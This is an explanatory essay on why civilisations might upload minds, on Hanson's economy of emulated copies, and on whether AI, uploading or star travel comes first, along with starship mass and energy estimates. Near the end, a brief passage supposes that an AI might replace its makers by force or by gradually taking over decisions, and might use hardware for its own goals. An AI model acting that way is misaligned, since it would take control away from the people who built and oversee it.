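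The rebuttal refutes the claim that a computing civilisation should be asleep today. Most of the computing in the universe's history could still happen in the far future, since the second figure in the water example is more than a trillion times the first. Whether anyone could do that much computing is uncertain. Bennett and colleagues mention that insulation has limits and that heat exchange gets slower and slower as the background thins out. They add that running any computation at a finite speed creates some disorder, beyond what comes from erasing errors.

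All of this assumes engines that waste nothing. A Dyson sphere, by contrast, radiates its heat directly into space, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating the seed corn. But the star would send that energy into space anyway. Minds that run on starlight therefore lose nothing by running now, and they permanently lose the light from every year they sleep.

Only a civilisation that could stop its star from shining and turn the star's whole mass into energy would really have this choice. Used at 10⁻⁸ K, the energy from the Sun's mass would be enough for about 2 × 10⁷⁸ bit erasures, some 10¹⁴ times as many as a sphere at the Earth's distance could perform in the five billion years or so that the Sun has left. The civilisation would have to act long before it used that energy, because uncontrolled matter keeps losing its order, especially in stars. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a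 cooling universe gives a civilisation one more reason to take over as much matter as it can, as early as it can.

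## Why would a civilisation give up its bodies?

One star could power about 34,000 times as many efficient uploads as it could feed living people, but this is a reason to upload only if a civilisation has a use for the extra capacity. Writers who expect uploading also point to the difficulty of keeping bodies alive in space, the chance of a much longer life, the advantages of greater intelligence and the low price of copied workers. These arguments rest on different premises, and some are much weaker than others.

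### More lives from the same sunlight

The argument from limited resources has four premises:

1. Energy and matter are limited.
2. An upload needs less of them than a living person does.
3. The civilisation is close enough to the limit for the saving to matter.
4. It wants to spend the saving on more lives, longer lives or richer ones.

The first premise is true of any star system. The second is false for today's chips and probably for any ordinary chip, so it needs hardware closer to the efficiency of a brain. With good enough hardware, the saving could be enormous. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined uploads in human-shaped bodies 7 millimetres tall, thinking and moving about 260 times faster than we do on 16 watts each. Billions could live in one high-rise building if it could be powered and cooled. But he assumed that a mind needs only 10¹⁵ instructions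 a second, the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's range. If it needs 10¹⁸, the same body would have to shed 16 kilowatts of heat, as much as eight electric kettles produce.

The third premise is the weakest for a civilisation that already travels in space. Growing food for eight billion people, at 10 kilowatts of sunlight each, takes about one five-trillionth of the Sun's light. The inhabitants of a crowded planet might feel pressed to upload, but a civilisation that can mine asteroids and build habitats has far more room than it needs.

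Continued growth would eventually fill that room. An Earth's mass of building material would house about 6 × 10¹⁹ living people, and a population of eight billion growing at 1% a year, slightly faster than ours does now, would reach that number in about 2,300 years. At 0.1% a year it would take about 23,000 years, and without growth it would never happen. So if growth continues, spaceflight only postpones the pressure, and a civilisation millions of years old has either reached the limit or stopped growing.

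Ćirković argues in *Against the Empire* (2008) that scarcity would matter less than most people expect. Stars turn less than 1% of their mass into usable energy, and the gravity of the dense remnant a star leaves behind holds at least ten times more energy. An efficient civilisation could therefore live off nearby resources for an immensely long time, whether or not it had uploaded its minds.

He also gives a reason, unrelated to shortage, to prefer software. He suggests judging a civilisation's success by how far it can shape its surroundings to its wishes. Matter is hard to reshape, whereas a digital world can be anything its inhabitants like. This is a good argument for virtual worlds, but a living person can visit one without uploading. It supports uploading only if people want to live there all the time, or to reshape their own minds as freely as their surroundings.

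### Keeping a body alive off its planet

Living people need air, warmth, food and shielding from radiation, and their bones and muscles waste away without weight. A ship or settlement has to meet these needs and limit the wasting. Dick, following MacGowan and Ordway, expects machines to tolerate vacuum, radiation, extreme temperatures and hard acceleration much better than people do. The argument is that if each embodied life off the planet costs a lot more than an uploaded one, a civilisation that moves into space will gradually leave its bodies behind.

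Bigger habitats need less shielding per person, though. The Earth's atmosphere puts about ten tonnes of air above every square metre of ground, so matching its protection takes about ten tonnes of material per square metre of wall. Doubling every dimension of a habitat gives it four times the wall area and eight times the space, which halves the shielding each resident needs. Spinning the habitat can replace gravity. Sealed ecosystems are harder, but a civilisation with centuries of practice in orbit would probably get them to work.

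Machines are also vulnerable in space. Cosmic rays flip bits in memory and slowly damage chips, and a machine far from home needs spare parts or a factory to make them. Software is still easier to protect than a living body, because a machine can store several copies and correct each one against the others.

Even if bodies stayed expensive, a civilisation that only wanted to mine asteroids or study another planet could send robots and keep its bodies at home, as humanity has done everywhere beyond the Moon. The hazards of space give a reason to upload only to people who want to go in person, and even they could adapt their bodies instead. Larrey and Puleio recall that the idea of the *cyborg*, a living body with built-in machinery, came from thinking about space travel. In 1960, Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline proposed adding devices that would help the body regulate itself in places it had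 not evolved for.

A civilisation that has settled its planetary system with living people has already overcome many of these difficulties. The argument is therefore strongest for beginners like us, and weakens as a civilisation gets better at living in space.

### Longer lives, spare copies and speed

Software does not age, and it is easy to back up. Hanson expects upload hardware to let people cheaply copy a mind's state from one machine to another. If an accident destroyed an upload, its friends could load the latest backup, and it would lose only its memories since then. Hanson expects uploads to come to treat this like forgetting a party because they were too drunk, though some people would call it death.

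Some invented numbers illustrate how much backups could extend a life. A person who never aged but had a 1-in-2,000 chance of a fatal accident each year would live for 2,000 years on average. Suppose an upload has copies at three sites, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of destruction in any year, and someone replaces lost copies at the start of each year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a billion. The real risk would be higher, because a war, a bankruptcy or a software fault could hit every copy at once.

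An uploaded mind might wear out even in a working machine. Hanson suggests that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, uploads might go mad or find it increasingly hard to learn. They could restart from an earlier backup, but they would then live a series of long lives, each without memory of the last, rather than one endless life.

Copying also creates a danger that no living person faces, because criminals who got hold of a single copy could make millions more and force them to work under torture. Hanson therefore expects uploads to be somewhat paranoid. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct and hesitate to travel as a transmission that somebody else could record.

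Running faster is useful for anyone whose work consists of thinking, but it makes journeys feel longer. To an upload running a thousand times faster than normal, a 40-year voyage would feel like 40,000 years unless the upload slowed down or paused. Hanson notes that fast uploads would find settling space slower and more forbidding than we do.

*Our futures in mind uploading*, a study of public attitudes, found that favourable views had increased significantly, and that more people would now upload if their body were dying. Respondents preferred a longer life to immortality. They disliked the idea of living on as an avatar in virtual reality and wanted a physical body, whose form mattered to them. Wanting a body doesn't rule out uploading, since an upload could run a robot body, but the robot would use some of the energy and matter that uploading is supposed to save.

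### The Intelligence Principle

Dick starts from what he calls the *Intelligence Principle*, which holds that cultures change mainly because they try to preserve and increase their knowledge and intelligence. In his words, "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved." He thinks a society that declines the chance risks being overtaken by a better-informed rival, as *Homo sapiens* overtook other human species. His argument does not require anyone to want a longer life.

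He also assumes that other civilisations could be very old, and that technological civilisations usually last much longer than the century or so that ours has. Sun-like stars first formed about 12.5 billion years ago, so if intelligence took five billion years to evolve, as it roughly did here, the earliest civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old. In his rough timetable, a civilisation is biological for the first 100 years of its computer age, a mixture with cyborgs and genetically engineered people from 100 to 1,000 years, and postbiological after that. The first electronic computers date from the 1940s, so humanity would be near the end of the biological stage.

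From this Dick concludes that only one civilisation in a million is biological, dividing a thousand biological years by a total life of a billion. If civilisations arise at a steady rate, and each spends B years in biological form out of a total life of L years, then the biological share at any moment is B/L. The calculation uses no data about aliens, and its result is inversely proportional to whatever L one assumes. Dick says that Carl Sagan and Frank Drake generally assumed an L of about a million years, and that even some pessimists allowed 10,000. He admits that the only real data point is our own century.

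The formula also assumes that every civilisation makes the change. The table shows the result if one in ten civilisations never does but lasts as long as the others.

| Average life of a civilisation | Biological share if all change after 1,000 years | Biological share if one in ten never changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 10 | 19% |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 billion years | 1 in a million | 10% |

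If civilisations last a long time, how common biological ones are depends almost entirely on the share that refuse to give up their bodies. It hardly matters whether the others take a thousand years or ten thousand to change. Even if only one civilisation in a thousand refused, biological civilisations would be a thousand times more common than Dick calculated.

Early deaths weaken his conclusion much less. Suppose that 99 civilisations in 100 destroy themselves after 500 years and the other one survives for a billion. Because the survivors last so much longer, still only about one civilisation in 20,000 would be biological at any given time.

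Much therefore depends on the word "will" in the Intelligence Principle. Dick concedes that there is no accepted theory of how cultures evolve, so he extends present trends using some general evolutionary ideas. His warning about peril applies only to a civilisation with rivals. Competing states or companies might well feel forced to adopt every improvement in intelligence, but a civilisation with one government and no neighbours could safely refuse. Human societies have sometimes refused a technology. Researchers cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has credibly reported cloning a person. That is weak evidence, since a cloned baby offers its makers little advantage and a civilisation might have to keep refusing for a thousand years.

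The principle also supports uploading only indirectly, since AI built from scratch would satisfy it too. A fresh upload is no more intelligent than the person it copies, so a society seeking intelligence would value uploads for what engineers could do with them next, such as running them at high speed or editing them.

### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson gives a mechanism that would work even if most people refused to upload:

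1. Uploading arrives while AI built from scratch still can't do most human jobs, so human-like minds can earn wages.
2. An employer can copy a trained upload for the price of the hardware, and the copy can start work immediately.
3. At least a few capable uploads are willing to multiply for as long as a copy can earn more than it costs to run.
4. They keep multiplying until wages fall to roughly that running cost.
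5. Living workers can't survive on such wages, and they leave the workforce.

The third step is hard to deny, because it needs only a few volunteers. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who thinks a copy's life would be worth living even on a low income. Hanson told Gizmodo that one good lawyer could become a billion good lawyers. That lawyer's copies would set the wage even if every other lawyer refused to be copied.

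The second step depends on cost. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 7 to 28 megawatts an upload would need today would cost $350 to $1,400 an hour, and at present prices the chips would cost more than the power. Nobody would hire an uploaded lawyer to read contracts at that price. But if ordinary chips became 200 times more efficient, which seems to be about as far as physics allows, the electricity would cost between $1.75 and $7 an hour. The upload would still use far more energy than a person, but employers compare running costs with wages, so uploads could take over the economy if the chips also became much cheaper.

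In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls these workers *ems*, short for emulations. Most would live in a few dense, hot cities, work nearly all the time and earn barely enough to exist. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that most would be copies of the best few hundred humans, typically running 1,000 times faster than a person. Many would last only a few hours, doing one task before ending or retiring. The era might be over in a year or two, which would feel like one or two thousand years to the ems.

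Living people do surprisingly well in Hanson's forecast. They lose their jobs but own much of the capital, so as a group they become rich. The economist Bryan Caplan argues (Econlib, 2016) that Hanson makes this sound more sinister than it is, since ems would dominate humans only in the way that employees "dominate" shareholders. Nobody in the forecast has to give up a body. The population becomes mostly software because software multiplies faster, and those who abstain leave what Hanson calls "a rich but marginalized lineage".

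That comfort depends on owning something besides the ability to work. Hanson advises people to swap some future wages for shares, because anyone who had only their labour would be left with nothing unless governments taxed and redistributed the new wealth. Uploading would seldom help such people, since employers would mostly want more copies of the few hundred people they already knew to be good.

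Ćirković thinks that biological motives disappear once minds become software, because uploads have no genes to pass on, no children to protect and no competitors for a niche. Hanson instead expects natural selection to return in a much faster form. Copies inherit their values far more reliably than children do, so the uploads most willing to copy themselves and work for little would soon outnumber the rest. Hanson's argument seems stronger, because selection needs only copies that multiply at different rates and some limit on how many can exist. A government that controlled copying could still prevent such selection, so the disagreement is partly about politics.

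If Hanson is right about selection, then once AI built from scratch can do the same work on cheaper hardware, employers will replace uploads with it, just as they replaced living people with uploads. He accepts that the upload era would end then. Competition therefore better explains why a civilisation might stop being mostly biological than why uploads would still exist a million years later.

Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the chance that his forecast is completely accurate below one in a thousand. The same could fairly be said of any detailed forecast, and the core of the argument could survive even if the hot cities and the few hundred favoured minds were wrong.

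### Grounds for refusal

In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight thinkers which idea posed the greatest threat to humanity. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Transhumanism*, chose the movement to free people from their biological limits. He argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature beneath their differences, and he worried that those who re-engineered themselves might claim more rights than those left behind.

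The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) replied, in a piece also titled *Transhumanism*, that rights need not rest on any such essence, and that a society can respect both modified and unmodified people. This answer works fairly well for better memories or longer lives. Copying is harder to accommodate, because if every copy can vote, an upload who makes a million copies has a million votes. Hanson accepts that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, and a society that prized that principle might reasonably forbid copying, or uploading altogether.

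Religious objections go further, because they concern what a person is. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), which Pope Leo XIV approved for publication, criticises the idea that self-awareness is a set of data that could be moved to something tougher than flesh. It treats the body as an integral part of human identity and likens the wish to escape it to Gnosticism, a family of ancient beliefs in salvation apart from the material world. It also warns of a split between an enhanced humanity and a "primitive" one doomed to extinction. The commission welcomes medical progress but objects to treating the body as raw material or an obstacle.

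Dick replies to Fukuyama that such objections leave out cultural evolution and may lose their force as the Intelligence Principle takes effect. But that reply uses the principle to dismiss evidence against it, because people who refuse an available way of increasing intelligence would show the principle to be false. Religious convictions can also outlast the thousand years that Dick allows for a civilisation to become postbiological. The Catholic Church is already about twice that old.

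Hanson's better reply is that refusal works only if nearly everyone refuses. If one country bans uploading, another can allow it and gain the workers. He argues that delay would make things worse, because computers would keep improving and the first uploads would run on cheap, fast hardware. A handful of early ones could then take nearly all the jobs before others caught up. He would rather allow uploading and tax it. A world government might enforce a ban on one planet, though Hanson thinks secret copying would still be possible. Settlements light years apart would be much harder to police.

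### Improving the body instead

People who want longer lives or sharper minds could stay biological. Larrey and Puleio cite the philosopher Stefan Sorgner's view that gene technologies and cyborg implants are more realistic than uploading. But Dick argues that genetic engineering can raise intelligence only as far as the structure of the brain allows. He is probably right that no living brain could run a thousand times faster, and nobody can copy one overnight.

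If medicine could stop ageing, uploading would mainly add protection from accidents. A cure would also leave fewer dying people, who are the most likely to volunteer for a destructive scan. A civilisation that cured ageing early might therefore never have many uploads, except where employers wanted copies.

Some people would probably stay embodied, and there could be many of them. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families averaged nine children for a century. At that rate, a million people who refused to upload would reach 6 × 10¹⁹, the most that habitats with the total mass of the Earth could hold, in about 21 generations, or some 600 years. No group has ever grown so fast for so long, but embodied people with room to expand could multiply too.

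People who kept their bodies would need the uploads to leave them room. Uploads can multiply as fast as factories can build computers, so they would easily win an open race for asteroids. Hanson expects uploads to keep to their cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while". In the longer term, he trusts shared institutions to protect humans. He argues that short people don't kill tall people and take their property because the two groups live together and nobody knows who would be next. He thinks exiling uploads to space would be a mistake because separated groups fight more often.

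### One known species

Larrey and Puleio report the objection that we cannot justifiably predict what other species would do from the only one we know. Such predictions are weaker still because nobody has uploaded even a human being. Larrey and Puleio also quote the philosopher Susan Schneider, who thinks the change from biological to synthetic intelligence could take only a few hundred years if the culture is favourable.

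Human cultures differ about uploading. According to *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), a Finnish sample generally disapproved of uploading a human mind into a computer, an android or a chimpanzee. In an American sample, people who knew more science fiction were more favourable, and traditionally religious people were less so. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Science fiction, science news, and attitudes toward speculative technologies*, surveyed 1,015 Americans and also found more support among those who watched more science fiction. These are correlations, and people who already favour such technologies may choose to watch more science fiction. Still, since approval varies this much among humans, it would be rash to assume that every alien civilisation would share American futurists' views on uploading.

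Some arguments for uploading depend much less on human psychology than others. Radiation damages every kind of living tissue, and the energy an upload needs depends on physics and the kind of mind copied. But the wish for immortality may be peculiar to animals that age and know that they do. Members of a species that did not age, or that cared about the colony and not the individual, might see little point in backing up their minds.

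Hanson's competition mechanism requires many separate agents who compete for work or resources, though they need not fear death or admire computers. Ćirković points out that an alien civilisation might consist of a single hive mind, which would have no competitors. It might still store a copy of itself in machines in case an asteroid hit its planet, but it could stop at one copy and keep its bodies.

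## Which would come first: uploading, artificial intelligence or travel to the stars?

In 2011 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the 100 Year Starship, a project to work out within a century how people might reach another star. Keith Wiley, a computer scientist who writes about uploading, responded in *Implications of Computerized Intelligence on Interstellar Travel* (H+ Magazine, 2011) that living people will probably never make the trip. He thought crewed starships were possible, and perhaps not very difficult, but he expected human-level AI or uploading to arrive first, after which nobody would bother to send living people.

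Wiley imagines running history many times and asking which of two technologies usually comes first. The bow would come before the aeroplane almost every time, and the printing press would usually come before the steam engine. He gives three reasons why the order is predictable. Some inventions are parts of later ones, or tools for making them, as the wheel is part of the wagon. Some need a bigger and richer society. For example, one person can build a dinghy but not an ocean-going ship. Others are harder because they need better physics or more difficult materials.

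The Americas developed apart from Eurasia for thousands of years, which makes them the one partial rerun of history we have. Farming came before cities in both places, as Wiley would expect. But the Incas ran an empire of around ten million people without iron or wheeled vehicles, which Eurasian empires of that size relied on. The order of developments seems dependable when one requires another, and much less so otherwise.

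### Three reasons and a sleeping crew

Wiley sets prerequisites aside because he doubts that a starship needs either AI or uploading, but an uncrewed ship would need some AI. A probe in trouble at the nearest star would wait eight and a half years for an answer from Earth, so Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, treat onboard AI as a requirement. A probe that surveys planets already studied by telescope could manage with the image recognition and scheduling software of 2018. One that builds a settlement out of local rock would need something much closer to general intelligence. Neither probe needs an upload, so these requirements place AI before the more ambitious probes but don't settle when uploading would come.

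Wiley expected AI and uploading to advance as by-products of ordinary computing and neuroscience, whereas few other industries need a starship engine. Judging by funding, he was right about AI but too optimistic about uploading. AI now attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. Spending on brain emulation is in the low tens of millions a year, roughly a ten-thousandth as much, according to the AI-assisted forum post behind some of the scanning estimates above. Uploading is therefore much closer to star travel than to AI in funding.

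How complex a starship must be depends on how fast it has to go. Wiley admits that the simplest starships are barely more complicated than ordinary rockets, and so perhaps simpler than AI or uploading. But they are very slow. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is now one light-day away, according to Digital Journal's *Voyager 1 spacecraft reaches one light-day milestone* (2026). At that pace it would take about 80,000 years to cover the distance to Alpha Centauri, and no crew and few machines would last that long. Faster ships need engines that nobody has built.

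That ranking also depends on where a civilisation lives. The two main stars of Alpha Centauri come almost as close to each other as Saturn is to the Sun, so a civilisation there could visit another star with rockets like ours long before it understood its own brains.

Wiley takes suspended animation more seriously than generation ships. Sleeping passengers need little room, are easier to shield from radiation, and can't mutiny. He calls it a safe bet that the technology will be ready in time, because the first clinical trials won approval in 2011. But doctors wanted it to keep severely injured people alive until they reached a hospital, and a 400-year voyage is nearly a million times longer than a four-hour trip.

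He thinks it hardly matters, because starship engines will come last and by then a computer crew will be cheaper than a sleeping one. The ship wouldn't need to carry a body for every uploaded mind, since robots could build the bodies on arrival. This is a good argument about cost, but a sleeping passenger arrives as the same living person who left, which would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks an upload is only a copy.

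### The record to December 2026

AI has pulled far ahead of uploading and interstellar travel. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models managed tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours, on harder tasks, by November 2026, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. This length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, according to a February 2026 forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

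Brain emulation has progressed as far as the fly. An emulation from March 2026 can walk and groom but can't form memories (Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026)). A new Stanford project aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but this would be a simulation trained on data, not an upload of anyone. The project's scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible.

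Of the three, interstellar flight has progressed least. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* concludes that the 100 Year Starship and similar efforts have achieved little. The best-funded project, Breakthrough Starshot, began in 2016, when the billionaire Yuri Milner pledged $100 million. Its engineers wanted to fire 100 gigawatts of laser light at a sail carrying a probe about as heavy as a paperclip. The probe would reach 20% of the speed of light in ten minutes and pass Proxima Centauri about two decades later.

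Starshot is now on hold. Its director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American that he was trying to pass parts of the work to others. The physicist Philip Lubin, whose ideas inspired the project, calculates that it spent about $4.5 million on some 30 contracts. James Benford, who led its sail team, calls that figure absurd and estimates $25 million. In *Starshot is a Success*, Benford (2026) says that the project paused in 2024 but has not been cancelled, and that its first phase did its job of looking for fatal flaws in the idea. Even by his account, the solutions exist only as concepts and need experiments. In March 2026, Breakthrough had not decided whether to start a second phase.

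Work on Starshot's parts continues elsewhere. *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood 2026) describes a reflective sheet 200 nanometres thick and 60 millimetres square. Starshot's sail would be four metres wide and have roughly 4,000 times the area. Students at Cornell University have tested small sails in orbit (Williams 2026, *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions*). The lasers are further off, because their price has to fall from $100 a watt to between one and five cents a watt. At $100 a watt, the full array would cost $10 trillion. Lubin expects the whole project to take 30 to 50 years of very hard work.

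Slower missions are closer to launch. A nonprofit group plans to send a small probe, the Fermi Explorer, towards Alpha Centauri by 2029 for under $15 million. The trip would take about 80,000 years (Wall 2026, *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029*). In September 2026 the group was only starting to raise the money and look for bidders (Boyle 2026, *Fermi Explorer team plans to launch a probe*). NASA plans to launch SR-1 Freedom, a craft with nuclear electric engines, by late 2028, but only to Mars (International Business Times 2026, *NASA's SR-1 Freedom Nuclear Spacecraft Set to Launch Ingenuity-Style Helicopters to Mars*).

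None of this brings a crewed starship much nearer. By Hein's figure of 100 tonnes per person, one living traveller needs about a hundred million times the mass of a Starshot probe. A ship for 1,000 people would weigh 100,000 tonnes, more than 200 times as much as the International Space Station.

So Wiley looks right that AI will come before star travel. In 2018 Hein and Baxter noted that forecasts for general AI and for the first star probe both fell around the middle of the century, but the two no longer seem likely to arrive together. The evidence is weaker for his view that uploading is also decades ahead of star travel. Schons expects a human emulation in the late 2040s but allows 20 to 50 years more, which overlaps with Lubin's dates for a laser-driven probe. Uploading would probably still come before a crewed ship, for which nobody has a credible date.

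AI could speed up work on both starships and uploading, but it can't remove the physical labour. By the forum post's estimate, scanning one human brain in a year would take the workforce of one large factory. That is far less work than building and fuelling a 100,000-tonne ship, so advanced AI would probably widen uploading's lead over crewed flight.

### If AI comes first, why upload anyone?

For most work, AI built from scratch would make uploads unnecessary. Developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, but each new person to be uploaded needs a fresh scan. AI is also far cheaper to run. The forum post assumes that an upload needs 20,000 of today's chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. At that rate, an upload that took three hours to write a 2,000-word memo would cost $120,000, while a language model could write one for a few cents. The same chips could run 1,250 to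 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

An upload also keeps the brain's design, whatever its job, and that design limits its speed. A detailed emulation updates every neuron 10,000 times per second of brain time, and the chips must exchange signals before each new step. At 1,000 times normal speed, each step would last a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, and a hall for 20,000 chips is bigger than that. The forum post puts the practical limit on today's machines at about five times normal speed, so Hanson's fast workers would need very different hardware.

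Some writers on AI safety worry that emulation research would speed up AI. Researchers would discover how parts of the brain learn long before anyone could copy a whole person, and AI companies could use those discoveries. The effect looks small at present. By the forum post's rough estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

All this suggests that uploads would make poor employees. If so, Hanson's economy of copies would fail, because uploads spread in it by earning wages. Being a poor employee matters much less to somebody who uploads to live longer and has savings. On the best ordinary chips that physics seems to allow, the electricity for one upload would cost roughly $15,000 to $61,000 a year. Many rich people could afford that, and the cost would be negligible for a civilisation with hardware as efficient as neurons.

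AI could also remove many of the obstacles to uploading. According to the forum post, once AI surpasses people at research, the software problems should be solved quickly, leaving physical steps that have to happen in sequence. Laboratory-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to work out the learning rules. Researchers would then test the rules on a mouse, and it would make sense to destroy a human brain only after that. The post's estimate for the whole process is about six months if everything works first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, but a year or more is more likely.

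This is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because the slowest learning rules could take a long time to check. But even a delay that is long by research standards would be short compared with a voyage between stars. If a 400-year voyage began on the day AI arrived and uploading came a century later, uploading would still be ready 300 years before the ship reached its destination.

The other reason to upload is that people may want to go themselves. Wiley says astronauts followed probes to the Moon because they could do things that the machines of the time could not, and because people wanted to stand there. AI removes the first reason but not the second. Wiley writes of uploading, "It is us," whereas he argues that even a clever probe is one of our tools.

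That distinction weakens Wiley's forecast. If AI arrives and uploading doesn't, anyone who wants to see another star in person still has to travel there bodily, so AI alone wouldn't end the demand for crewed ships. His "never" therefore depends on uploading, and on travellers believing that the upload would really be them. He leaves aside whether it would be, because that question would derail his article.

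A civilisation choosing its successors might also have more reason to think that uploads are conscious than that artificial intelligences are. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons applies to machines that copy a brain's organisation, which a language model doesn't do. The argument would persuade only a functionalist, but a wrong choice could lead to a future of unconscious machines, which the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio call rather bleak in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*.

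Rees and Livio expect machines to take over regardless. They argue that chemistry limits the size and processing power of living brains, that ours may already be near the limit, and that computers aren't limited in this way. Machines might surpass us within a century or two and could then last for billions of years. Perhaps they would live in deep space, where the lack of gravity could let them build on a huge scale. If so, any aliens we detect are far more likely to be electronic than living.

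The reasoning is close to Dick's and, like his, leaves out civilisations that never give up their bodies. It also implies that a contest decided by intelligence would favour AI built from scratch over uploaded copies of living brains.

The choice may never be that clear. Centauri Dreams quotes Rees describing a gradual path, in which people modify their genes, then add machine parts, and finally give way to fully artificial minds. If each machine part did the job of the neurons it replaced, the result would be an upload made by Chalmers's gradual method. If the parts did the thinking but worked differently from the neurons, the result would be closer to an AI with a human ancestor.

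### Who would make the journey?

A civilisation with both AI and uploading could send the AI first. Hein and Baxter describe a "Founder" probe that would build on a large scale from local material. They intend it to build habitats for living people, but it could also build computers. The uploads could stay at home until the machines reported that the power supply worked, and would lose only time if the probe failed. AI would make uploads more likely to travel, because it would do the dangerous early work.

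AI could also serve people who never upload. It could maintain a generation ship, or build a habitat before the ship arrived. Hein and Baxter also cite a proposal to send embryos or human cells and have AI raise the children at the destination. Wiley would then be right that no living crew makes the crossing, but biological humans would still live around another star. The children would grow up without human parents in a place where nobody had lived before, so a society might reasonably forbid the plan.

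Or the AI might replace its makers, either by force or because they handed it more decisions each generation and eventually died out. Whether anyone was uploaded would then depend on the AI's goals. It might keep copies of its makers because they had built it to be loyal, or it might use the hardware for itself.

A society that feared this could halt AI development and try to upload people first, hoping that minds copied from humans would keep human values. Nearly everyone would have to agree to the halt and keep to it until uploading worked, even though AI would be easier to develop. The forum post gives a deliberately rough 1% chance that both uploads would help in this way and the world would agree to wait for them. It also casts doubt on whether uploads would be safer than AI, since small errors in the learning rules could alter a person's judgement.

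## How would uploading change a starship?

At a tenth of the speed of light, every kilogram of a starship has 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, about what a large power station generates in five days. A 1,000-tonne ship would have 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, about nine months of the world's present energy use, before counting engine losses. Kinetic energy is proportional to mass, so if uploading removed 99% of the ship's mass, the same energy could push the rest to about 75% of the speed of light.

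The engine also has to deliver that energy quickly. A 1,000-tonne ship that took a year to reach a tenth of light speed would need an average of 14 terawatts, about 70% of the power humanity uses. According to *Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018), nuclear power plants produce less than ten gigawatts each, and the reactors on submarines and aircraft carriers less than one.

A rocket must also accelerate the fuel it has not yet burnt, which makes every kilogram of payload far more expensive:

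m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / vₑ)

m₀ is the mass at launch, m₁ is the mass once the fuel is gone, Δv is the total change in speed and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. If a fusion engine's exhaust leaves at 3% of light speed, the rocket needs 28 kilograms at launch for every kilogram that reaches 10% of light speed. Stopping at the other end doubles Δv, which squares the ratio to nearly 800 kilograms at launch for every kilogram that arrives.

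A better engine would help a lot. *The Ultimate Rocket, the Ultimate Energy Source* (Tipler, 2024) proposes one that turns hydrogen entirely into neutrinos, which leave at almost the speed of light. The ratio for speeding up and stopping would be only about 1.2. Tipler argues that such a reaction must be possible because the universe contains far more matter than antimatter, but nobody knows how to build an engine that uses it.

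### What living passengers weigh

Designs for generation ships differ in mass by a factor of several million, mostly because their designers disagree about how much countryside the passengers need. The first four rows below use figures that Hein and colleagues collected. These masses leave out fuel, which would weigh four to ten times the mass shown. The last row, for comparison, allows 10 kilograms of data storage per person.

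| Design | Passengers | Mass without fuel | Speed (% of light) | Kinetic energy, as world energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzmann starship, like a dense city | 20,000 at departure | 300,000 tonnes | 0.9 | 1.7 years |
| Stacked rings, like suburbs | 100,000 | 10 million tonnes | 1 | 71 years |
| "Dry world", like open country | 250,000 | 200 billion tonnes | 0.5 | 360,000 years |
| "Wet world", mostly water | 250,000 | 2.2 trillion tonnes | 0.5 | 3.9 million years |
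| Stored minds | 20,000 | 200 tonnes | 1 | 12 hours |

A civilisation with a Dyson sphere could easily power even a world ship carrying biological people, since the ship's kinetic energy equals less than seven seconds of the Sun's output. For a civilisation with far less energy, the ship's mass determines whether it can fly. Hein and colleagues cite a cost of about 10¹⁶ dollars for a world ship, roughly 80 times what the world economy now produces in a year. They expect humanity to be able to afford one between 2300 and 3000, but think that lighter ways to travel will probably exist by then.

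A living crew can't save mass by being very small, because a small closed population becomes inbred or dies out after an accident. Estimates of the smallest safe crew range from 98, with strict rules about who has children with whom, to 44,000. Uploads have no such minimum, so a crew of a dozen would be possible.

Uploaded crews might not travel as light as the table suggests, though. Michael Ulrich, writing for Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, points out that a digital crew would probably want to bring a lot with them. Some uploads would be content in a virtual world, but others would want to act in the physical one.

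### Storing a mind and running one

The largest solid-state drives hold about 120 terabytes and weigh around 200 grams. A mind of 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 25 to 42 of them, together weighing 5 to 8 kilograms. These drives lose their data after some years without power, so the ship would have to switch them on occasionally and rewrite the data.

Running an uploaded mind on today's chips would take 10,000 to 40,000 processors. A server with eight of them weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers alone would weigh 160 to 650 tonnes, more than the 100 tonnes of ship that a living traveller needs. The ship would also have to carry a reactor to supply the 7 to 28 megawatts, because there is no usable sunlight between the stars.

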